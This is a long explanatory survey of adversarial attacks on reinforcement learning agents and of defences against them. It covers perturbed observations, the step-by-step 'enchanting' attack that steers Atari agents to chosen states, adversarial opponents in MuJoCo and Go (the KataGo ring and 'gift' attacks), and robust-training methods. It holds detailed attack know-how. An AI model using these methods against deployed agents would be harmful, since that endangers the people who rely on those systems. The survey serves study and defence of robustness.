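They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. FGSM reached a randomly chosen wrong class for 51 percent of images and the hardest class to reach for 1 percent, even though they kept raising ε in search of a value that worked. Their own method succeeded every time, with an average limit of 0.013 for random targets. A version of FGSM that takes many small steps also succeeded every time, with changes of about the same size, so much of the advantage seems to come from searching for longer. The new method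 was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. It also always defeated defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent.

Lin and colleagues stopped the optimiser once the largest change to any input fell below 0.007, slightly less than two steps of 8-bit brightness.

### Leading the agent to a chosen state

An attacker who can force any single action can in principle force a whole sequence of them, and so decide where the agent ends up. Lin and colleagues called this the enchanting attack. The attacker picks a target state, described by its screen image, and a number of steps H in which to reach it. At each step the attack proceeds as follows:

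1. The attacker draws 2,000 random sequences of H actions.
2. A video prediction network, trained on recordings of the game, predicts the image that each sequence would lead to.
3. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences whose predicted images are closest to the target, and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, the best sequence becomes the plan.
4. The attacker uses the Carlini–Wagner method to alter the current observation so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.
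5. The game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the state that results.

Replanning at every time step lets the attacker recover if the agent does something unexpected or the prediction is wrong. The prediction network needs no information about the agent, but step 4 requires the agent's weights.

Lin and colleagues generated target states by pausing a game, playing H random actions and recording the resulting state. They then returned to the saved position and tried to bring the agent to that state. They did this from ten points spread over each game, with H from 1 to 120. For targets within 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games, against both DQN and A3C agents.

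The attack worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Both games contain several enemies that move at random, which made the video predictions less accurate. Because the attack's plan depends on these predictions, the attack should be hardest to carry out in unpredictable places, such as busy streets. Better prediction networks would help only up to a point, because no network can predict truly random movement.

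The success rates are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image, measured by a normalised Euclidean distance over the pixels. Much of an Atari screen is fixed background, and a ball or a single enemy covers few pixels, so two images can be close even when the ball or enemy is in the wrong place. They also did not report how often an undisturbed agent would have ended up just as close, which could happen quite often when H is small. They suggested that such an attack could make a self-driving car hit an obstacle, but they chose their targets at random and did not try to lead an agent into a disaster. That might be harder, because a competent policy might keep the agent well away from disasters.

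### Causing the worst action

Every attack on a policy needs some definition of a bad action. In December 2017, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, argued that Huang and colleagues had used the wrong one. Making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst action more likely, because the probability may go to an action that is nearly as good as the best. Suppose an agent has three actions:

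| Action | Q-value | Normal probability | After an attack on the best action | After an attack that favours the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average Q-value | | 0.77 | 0.82 | −0.21 |

The attack on A cuts the probability of choosing A from 0.60 to 0.10, but the agent does slightly better than before because it also picks C less often. The distinction between changing a choice and making performance worse hardly exists for an image classifier, since any wrong label usually counts as an error.

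Pattanaik and colleagues defined the worst action a_w as the one with the lowest Q-value, and had the attacker minimise

J = −log π(a_w | s)

which is the same as making a_w as likely as possible. For a Q-network, π is again the softmax of the Q-values. Lin and colleagues had already aimed at the same action when they attacked DQN agents, because a DQN agent's least preferred action is the one with the lowest Q-value. For A3C they used the action with the lowest probability, which is a less reliable guide. If a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, that small difference says little about which would do more harm.

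Pattanaik and colleagues also used the Q-values to choose among candidate changes. They generated several candidates, either by drawing random noise or by moving random distances along the gradient of J. For each one, they computed the action the agent would take and looked up that action's Q-value in the true state, then kept the candidate with the lowest value. FGSM, by contrast, produces a change without computing how the agent will respond to it.

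They tested these attacks on agents trained with double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. The tasks were cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and mountain car, in which it must get an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient-based candidates did the most damage, followed by the random ones. Both did more damage than the attack from Huang and colleagues, and more than an attack that followed the gradient for several steps without checking the result.

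Cart-pole has only two actions, push left and push right, so lowering the probability of the better one raises that of the worse one by the same amount. The new definition of the attacker's goal therefore can't explain any advantage there, so the advantage must come from other differences, most likely from trying several changes and checking each with the Q-values. Trying several changes probably also explains why random noise did so well in cart-pole, although it barely affects Atari agents. A cart-pole observation has only four numbers, so a few random draws have a good chance of including a harmful direction, while they would almost never include one in an Atari image with thousands of pixels.

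All the earlier attacks had targeted agents that play from images. Such agents should be especially vulnerable, according to the linear argument for FGSM, because they have so many inputs. Pattanaik and colleagues showed that agents with only a handful of inputs can fail too. Their double DQN agents lost more reward under attack than agents that used radial basis functions, which estimate Q-values by adding up smooth bumps centred on fixed states. They suggested that a deep network's estimates change more abruptly between neighbouring states, but they did not test this.

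Pattanaik and colleagues called their attack optimal, which is true only in a narrow sense. A Q-value is the return expected if the agent acts well from the next step onwards, but an attacker who continues to interfere can prevent that. For example, a car might be able to swerve onto the verge, for a penalty of 5, or drift towards a cliff, for a penalty of 1 if it corrects its course a moment later and 100 if it doesn't. The swerve has the worse Q-value, because Q-values are calculated as if the car will correct its course. An attacker who can also block the correction would choose the cliff. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) makes this point in general terms, and describes attacks based on the undisturbed agent's policy or Q-values as a first-order approximation of an optimal attack.

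### Training on worst-action attacks

Pattanaik and colleagues wanted to make agents more robust, particularly to physical changes such as a heavier cart or a slipperier floor. Designers of robust controllers usually prepare for such changes by varying the physics during training or by adding an opponent that pushes the agent around. Pattanaik and colleagues instead falsified the agent's observations and left the physics unchanged. An agent that keeps choosing bad actions because of false observations experiences many of the worst courses an episode can take, and can learn to recover from them.

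The researchers first trained agents normally, then continued training them under the gradient-based attack. They used double DQN and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. DDPG trains a policy that outputs one action and a critic that estimates that action's Q-value. They then changed the physics and compared each agent with one that had trained normally for the same number of steps. They averaged results over 100 episodes for each setting and used four random seeds.

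The attacked agents earned higher returns over a wide range of settings in cart-pole, mountain car and two simulated robots, the hopper and HalfCheetah. In mountain car, they did better when the engine was barely strong enough to get the car to the top. No policy could succeed with less power, and the ordinary agent managed easily with more. This would make sense if the training taught better control, which matters most when there is little power to spare.

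However, Pattanaik and colleagues reported the retrained agents' robustness only to changed physics, not to the false observations an attacker would use. Zhang and colleagues later trained DDPG agents the same way, with attacks on half of the training steps, and tested them against false observations in five simulated tasks. Under the strongest of several attacks, these agents did worse than ordinary agents in three tasks and only slightly better in the other two. In the hopper task, their return under attack was 41, compared with 606 for the ordinary agent.

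### What the attackers gained from value estimates

Kos and Song used A3C's value network only to decide when to attack. Lin and colleagues used Q-values to choose both the moment and the action in their attacks on DQN, but against A3C they used the policy's probabilities instead of its value network. Their enchanting attack aimed for a target image, so it did not use value estimates. Pattanaik and colleagues argued that the Q-function already contains information about the worst sequence of actions, which would make a video prediction network unnecessary. This is true for an attacker who wants to lower the return, but a Q-function does not show how to reach an arbitrary state. Pattanaik and colleagues' own attack used Q-values to select the worst action and to check each candidate change.

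An A3C or DDPG agent needs its critic only for training, so an owner can delete the critic before deployment. A DQN agent uses its Q-values to choose actions, so its owner can't delete them. An attacker who has access to a critic can still use it incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues found an error in the DDPG attack from Pattanaik and colleagues. A false observation ŝ changes the agent's action but leaves the world in the true state s, so the attacker should minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)). Pattanaik and colleagues had used the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), a value that can also fall just because ŝ resembles a bad situation. The corrected attack was more successful.

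Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can do without the original critic. They watched a finished agent act, trained a new Q-function on the rewards it collected, and penalised that function for changing sharply when the action changed only slightly. Their victims were agents trained with PPO, whose critic estimates V(s) but not Q-values, so the attack with the original critic could only look for observations that resembled bad states. The average returns were:

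| Simulated robot | No attack | Random noise | Original critic | New Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 779 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,036 |

For Walker2d and Humanoid, the attack with the original critic did no more harm than random noise, while the attack with the new Q-function reduced the agents' return by about four-fifths. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that used no value estimate and pushed the agent's action as far as possible from its normal one. It reduced Humanoid's return to 1,140 but left Walker2d's at 4,469.

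## Can an opponent defeat an agent without altering its inputs?

The test-time attacks of 2017 changed the numbers that reached the victim's network, which few people could do without access to the victim's software. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or delete a building. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but can't alter anyone else's orders. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used these examples to argue for a threat model in which the attacker controls a second agent in the victim's environment and can influence the victim only through that agent's actions. The observations the victim receives are therefore unaltered.

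### Turning a game into a learning problem

The setting is one of Shapley's Markov games. At each step the adversary chooses an action a, the victim chooses an action b, and T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of each next state s′. If both players keep learning, the best strategy for each of them keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by fixing the victim's policy π. For the adversary, the victim is then just another part of the environment, and the probabilities that matter are

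T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Suppose that when the adversary crouches, the victim steps left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and that it falls half the time after stepping left and a tenth of the time after stepping right. Crouching then makes the victim fall with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, and the adversary can use this tactic without knowing why it works.

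Averaging the adversary's reward in the same way leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one agent. The attacker can't calculate T′ without knowing π, but it doesn't need to, because the adversary can learn by playing the victim many times, without access to the victim's weights or gradients. Assuming a fixed victim is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

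Littman had trained challengers against frozen policies in much the same way in 1994, and Behzadan and Munir had tested self-driving cars against an adversarial car. But a driver who wants a collision may be able to cause one no matter how well the other car drives, so a crash doesn't prove that the victim made a mistake. Gleave and colleagues therefore studied zero-sum games.

### Opponents that win lying down

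Trapit Bansal and colleagues had built the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and published agents trained to play them. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent has fallen. Each agent observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

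The victims had learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or its training partner. Each victim had played randomly chosen older versions of its partner for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. At the end of each episode, the adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw.

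In You Shall Not Pass, the best of five adversaries won 86 percent of its games as the blocker without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. A normal blocker, which stands and tries to get in the way, won 47 percent.

The researchers tested whether the runner failed only because it had never met an opponent on the ground. They tried a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all, and both won less than 1 percent of the time. The same two baselines also won less than 1 percent in Sumo, but as much as 30 to 50 percent in Kick and Defend. Unfamiliarity alone may therefore explain a good part of the adversaries' success in Kick and Defend, but not in You Shall Not Pass.

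The researchers then blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's joint positions with fixed values from a typical start:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker but beat the adversary 99 percent of the time. So the adversary had been winning because of what the runner observed, not by blocking its way. An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average for having more information, since it can ignore what doesn't help, but these policies had not learned to ignore an opponent lying on the floor.

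In Sumo an agent that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. It won 88 percent of games against one victim, which tended to fall while trying to tackle it. Against two others it won 62 and 45 percent, less than the strongest normal opponents did. The attack mostly failed when four-legged "ant" robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attributed this to the ant having fewer joint positions for the adversary to vary, 15 compared with the humanoid's 24. That would fit the argument that networks with more inputs are easier to mislead. But an ant is also much harder to knock over than a humanoid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

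The researchers recorded the outputs of the 128 hidden units in each victim's policy network. They fitted a statistical model to the outputs from games against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the outputs from other games were under that model. The outputs were least probable in games against adversaries and slightly more probable in games against random opponents. In humanoid Sumo, however, the outputs from games against two other normal opponents were as improbable as those from games against the random one. Unusual network activity is therefore not enough to show that a victim is under attack.

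Gleave and colleagues also tried the obvious defence of continuing the victim's training against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. One that trained against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose to 57 percent. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first had. The new adversaries also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the runner's confusion and left the attacker with a more physical method, which Gleave and colleagues took as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale.

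*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) improved the attack by giving the adversary a more informative reward. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write candidate reward functions, trained an adversary on each, and gave the best one's results back to the model for the next round. In Sumo, for example, the final function rewards the adversary for staying upright and for destabilising its opponent. They then trained the adversary further on the moments when acting randomly would hurt the victim most. Their adversary won 85 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass, 65 percent in Sumo and 91 percent in Kick and Defend, compared with 51, 37 and 68 percent for their own run of Gleave and colleagues' method. The 51 percent is far below the original 86, which came from the best of five training runs, so differences between setups can matter as much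 as differences between methods. Jiang and colleagues also let the attacker see the victim's observations.

### Does every fixed player have a weakness?

It may seem obvious that an opponent who can practise against a frozen policy will eventually beat it. In a zero-sum game this isn't always true. Let U(μ, π) be the adversary's average payoff when it plays policy μ against the victim's policy π, and let U* be its payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of π is

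max over μ of U(μ, π) − U*

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because no strategy gives the opponent an average gain. If the player picks rock 40 percent of the time and the others 30 percent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of the rounds and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.1. Any trained adversary gives a lower bound on a victim's exploitability, because a better one may exist.

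The objection applies to any policy that falls short of perfect play, and nobody expected the robots to play perfectly. Gleave and colleagues replied that the victims had trained by self-play so that they would hold up against opponents, and that self-play had produced agents strong enough to compete with the best humans at Go. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own, and such strategies can't be exploited in a zero-sum game. The adversaries' success showed that these victims were not close to an equilibrium and had faults that long training by self-play had not exposed.

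The humanoids played poorly, however, and a much stronger player might have far fewer weaknesses. Go was a good game for testing this because the best programs had long surpassed humans.

### Adding meaningless stones to a Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. Most strong programs follow AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. A network takes the position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. More search makes the program stronger, and researchers measure search in simulations, or "visits", per move.

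Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, adapted adversarial examples to Go. Nobody can change a board imperceptibly, so they added one or two stones that make no difference to the game. They estimated the chance of winning with KataGo, the strongest public Go program, running 800 simulations, and counted a stone as meaningless if it changed that estimate by at most 0.1. An attack on move choice succeeded if the attacked program played well on the original board but chose a move on the altered board that lowered its chance of winning by at least 0.5. For example, the attack succeeds if black has an 80 percent chance of winning with or without the extra stones, but the program, playing black, chooses a move that lowers it to 25 percent.

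A game has about 600,000 altered boards to check, and running the examiner on each would take far too long. Lan and colleagues searched backwards from the end of the game, because a move that matters late in the game usually mattered earlier too and needs no second check. An attack on the estimate of who will win requires the examiner's estimate to move by at most 0.1 and the program's to be wrong by at least 0.5, so the program's estimate on the altered board must differ from the examiner's on the original by at least 0.4. Checking this first ruled out over 99 percent of the boards without running the examiner again. The search was usually more than 100 times faster than trying every board.

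Without search, each of the four programs they tested made a losing move somewhere in at least 92 percent of the games. They tested KataGo with search on 19 games that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They could make KataGo blunder in all 19 games when it ran 25 simulations per move, and in 13 when it ran 50. After a short look, amateur players agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90 percent of sampled cases. The amateurs recognised all the sampled blunders by networks without search, but only 70 percent of those by programs with search, because search tends to remove the crudest mistakes.

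The networks were vulnerable partly because they relied too much on the latest moves, which they receive as input along with the board. Averaging KataGo's output over the true move order and a rearranged one lowered the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84 to 58 percent.

The attack is less realistic than an adversarial opponent, because someone has to add the extra stones to the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that the added moves make it look as if the program had just played a poor move itself. An attacker who could force a move on the program would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could find bad positions but had no systematic way to steer a program into them.

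### Winning on a technicality

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to play against KataGo by the rules. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights. Like KataGo, the adversary used tree search, but its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary does. A randomly initialised adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first trained against an old version that KataGo's developers had published, then against stronger ones.

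The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. The adversary's training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. It claimed one corner of the board and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game with a win for the adversary.

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won. When humans finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead (impossible for their owner to save) and remove them before counting. The adversary's scattered stones were dead by this standard. But the match used Tromp–Taylor rules, under which an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so KataGo needed to capture the stones before passing. Lan and colleagues also wrote that the adversary still loses to KataGo under a realistic judgement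 of the game.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and received them as an input, and that they had switched off an option that makes it pass early to be polite to humans. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a commenter confirmed that the option was off but noted that KataGo had trained with a modified version of the rules, which doesn't require players to capture dead stones in their territory. But according to Wang and colleagues' paper, the modification removes dead stones only from areas enclosed by groups that the opponent could never capture, even if their owner passed every turn. They scored their games this way, and the adversary still won. Lead author Tony Wang conceded online that the win was a technicality, though one that KataGo's training had covered.

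The reply answers the charge that the researchers changed the rules on KataGo, but the weakness was still minor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that even a small amount of search stops the attack. To find a more serious weakness, they added a rule to KataGo that forbids it to pass while passing could still change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But passing is the only safe move in some positions, and another adversary learned to set these up.

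### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

The researchers trained a second adversary against the version that could not pass early, and gave the victim more and more search as training went on. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The capture settles the game under any scoring rules. The adversary used 600 visits per move:

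| KataGo's visits per move | Restricted passing? | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because at 10 million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

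KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before it loses its ring of stones, when it's too late to save them. An amateur would notice the danger much earlier.

The cyclic adversary is also a better answer to the objection about fixed players. Wang and colleagues accepted that KataGo must have weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. They wanted to know how hard the weaknesses are to find, so they measured how much computing the attack used. They also required the results to be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Training a better Go player would not produce this pattern. The attack used 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, or about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor,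 which is far more than the first attack needed.

Other researchers were attacking a similar program at the same time. Wang and colleagues report that Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 search visits.

Without further training, the cyclic adversary beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games. These rates are low, but the adversary plays so badly that it would be expected to win no games, and its search still assumed that the opponent was KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, applied the idea much more successfully. After studying the adversary's games, he played without computer help and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public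 server. He even won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the ring against several more programs. An attacker who finds a weakness in an open-source system may therefore be able to use it against closed systems they have never examined.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting about one in a thousand of KataGo's training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the cyclic attack, as *Adversarial policies in Go* describes. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

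Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence on networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training as the one from May 2023. They also tested two defences of their own. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
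|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
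| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which was new, exploits Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, a rule that prevents endless loops. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids that capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

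For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. Over nine rounds, the victim learned to beat each adversary it had met, usually more than 95 percent of the time. But the final adversary still won often, and a new adversary that had never met the earlier victims won most games at 512 visits after training with less than 5 percent of the victim's computing. The new adversary's win rate collapsed at 4,096 visits, which shows that the defence did make the program harder to attack with little computing. Finding each new attack took 18 times as much computing as defending against it.

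All the adversaries in the series attacked rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A person finds them all about equally easy to defend, but the networks had to learn them almost case by case. Tseng and colleagues judged that this failed their first criterion for robustness, that nobody should be able to make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. Their other two criteria were that an attack should take a lot of computing to train, and that the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

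### What self-play leaves out

The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which all the vulnerable programs had probably used. Convolutional networks start from small patches of the board and combine them step by step. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on a big ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it beat professionals in two games out of three. It still lost to the cyclic attack, and even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

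With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the most likely remaining cause. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spots. If neither recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, so the games contain few examples to learn from. The cyclic adversary is a clear exception to an earlier theory that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make self-play safer at high levels.

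The evidence against self-play is still indirect, because the programs also share a search method and use deep networks. Tseng and colleagues didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. A more direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program in another way and attack it. For the training, they suggested methods that use a varied population of opponents, and DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium and plays the board game Stratego well. Another option is to update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, instead of keeping it fixed.

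### Bystanders and partners

Two-player games don't cover settings such as roads, where many agents share a space and most are not opponents. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker control of bystanders, which move around in the victims' environment but take no part in their task. The attacker may not know the victims' reward, so the researchers rewarded the bystanders for damage to the victims and delay, which are visible signs of failure. Each bystander sees only part of the scene, so a network with memory estimates this reward from what the bystander has observed so far.

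In the reported experiments, bystanders cut the victims' win rate by 87 to 96 percent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, by 80 percent on a simulated highway and by 40 percent at a simulated intersection. The estimated reward usually worked much better than a conventional one, although on one StarCraft map both lowered the win rate by 90 percent.

These figures are harder to interpret than those from Go. A car that stops in the middle of a junction delays even a perfect driver, so a lower win rate may reflect obstruction rather than a fault in the victim's policy. Blinding the victims to the bystanders, as Gleave and colleagues did with their runner, would help distinguish the two.

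The same difficulty arises when agents are supposed to cooperate, because a partner can ruin any joint task by refusing to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the adversary to rule this out. The attacker solves

minimise U_victim(α, π) over m, subject to α ∈ BR(m)

where π is the fixed victim, α is the adversary and BR(m) is the set of best responses to another policy m. The attacker doesn't choose α directly. It chooses m, and α has to be the policy that serves the adversary's own interests best when it plays with m. An adversary that harms the victim only by acting against its own interests whoever its partner is can't meet this condition. If a victim does badly with an adversary that does meet it, the cause is more likely to be a failure to adapt to a sensible but unfamiliar partner.

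Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which a multi-agent policy does badly. It needs no gradients or training, so it should take much less compute than the attack on KataGo. But as with Lan and colleagues' altered boards, finding a situation in which a policy fails doesn't show that an opponent could create that situation.

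## Have defences held up against stronger attacks?

The repaired Go programs learned to beat the adversaries they had trained against but often lost to new ones. Several defences against disturbing forces and false observations also looked robust until somebody attacked them with a better method. Later defences have done better. By 2022, the best defence for four simulated robots kept more than half of the agent's return under every attack its developers tried, while the strongest attacks cut an undefended agent's return by more than 80 percent.

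### Training against an opponent that pushes

The earliest of these methods was designed for imperfect simulators rather than attackers. A walking policy can fail on a real floor because the simulator had the friction or the robot's mass slightly wrong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson et al., 2017) treated such errors as extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. A robot that has learned to cope with the most harmful forces should also cope with simulator errors, without its designers having to list them all.

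Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains two policies. The protagonist μ controls the robot. The adversary ν pushes on chosen parts of its body, such as the foot of the one-legged hopper, or the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. If R(μ, ν) is the protagonist's expected return, the two policies aim at

max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν)

which is Shapley's max–min with a neural network for each player. Computing it exactly would take far too long, so Pinto and colleagues alternated. They trained the protagonist for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary against a frozen protagonist, and so on. A single fixed adversary would be less useful, because the protagonist could simply learn its habits.

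In RARL, the largest force the adversary can apply determines how pessimistic the training is. If that limit is zero, RARL is ordinary training. Too high a limit makes training unstable, and in the extreme case the protagonist can never do its task.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task, many more than most studies of attacks. On four simulated robots, RARL achieved a higher average return than plain TRPO even when nothing disturbed the robot. The team also reported that RARL's policies performed better with changed mass and friction.

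According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues trained agents under FGSM attacks in 2017. However, they mainly wanted robustness to changed physical parameters, and they tested the agents against only fairly weak attacks.

In RARL, the policy and its adversary both observe the true state. The method therefore protects against forces and altered physics, but there is no particular reason to expect its policies to withstand false observations. Its protection against forces is also uncertain once someone trains a new adversary against the finished policy. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such a test on driving policies, using an adversary that disturbed acceleration and steering. The undefended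 policy had no collisions at first, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary learned. Policies trained with RARL received about as little reward as the undefended one. Policies failed less often if they had trained against an adversary whose reward was not simply the negative of the driver's.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports a similar test, with ten new adversaries for each finished policy. RARL was fairly robust to simple noise in the actions, but a policy trained against a group of adversaries did better than RARL against the new ones. The successful version of group training updated only the few adversaries that did the most harm. A version that updated all of them performed badly even against the most harmful adversary in its own training group.

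RARL can also fail during training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary may learn faster than the protagonist and apply forces too violent for the protagonist to learn from. Later methods added stability conditions from control engineering, which require extra tuning. Others let the adversary change only the agent's actions, which limits the harm it can do but prepares the agent better for faulty actions than for lasting changes in the physics.

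### A model of false observations

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues developed a separate mathematical model for the other kind of attack, on observations. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds an attacker ν to an ordinary decision problem. In each state s, the attacker chooses which observation to show the agent from a permitted set B(s). In most experiments, B(s) contains everything within ε of the true observation in the max norm.

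At each step, the agent receives the false observation ν(s) and chooses an action from π(a | ν(s)). The environment's next state still depends on the true state s and that action. For instance, a car whose satellite navigation is wrong by a few metres may turn too early and hit a wall.

For a fixed policy π, the return under the worst possible attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

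This has the same form as the equation for an agent planning its own actions, except that the "action" is now the choice of ŝ and the planner wants the lowest value. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is therefore itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's reward is −r, and the next state follows the probabilities

P′(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

Like the adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained, this attacker can learn by trial and error without knowing π or P. Because it learns from whole episodes, it can also plan several steps ahead, unlike an attack computed separately for each frame.

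The defender has a harder problem. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. In an SA-MDP, a randomised policy can do better than any deterministic one, and Zhang and colleagues proved that sometimes no single policy is best from every state, because raising the expected return from one state lowers it from another.

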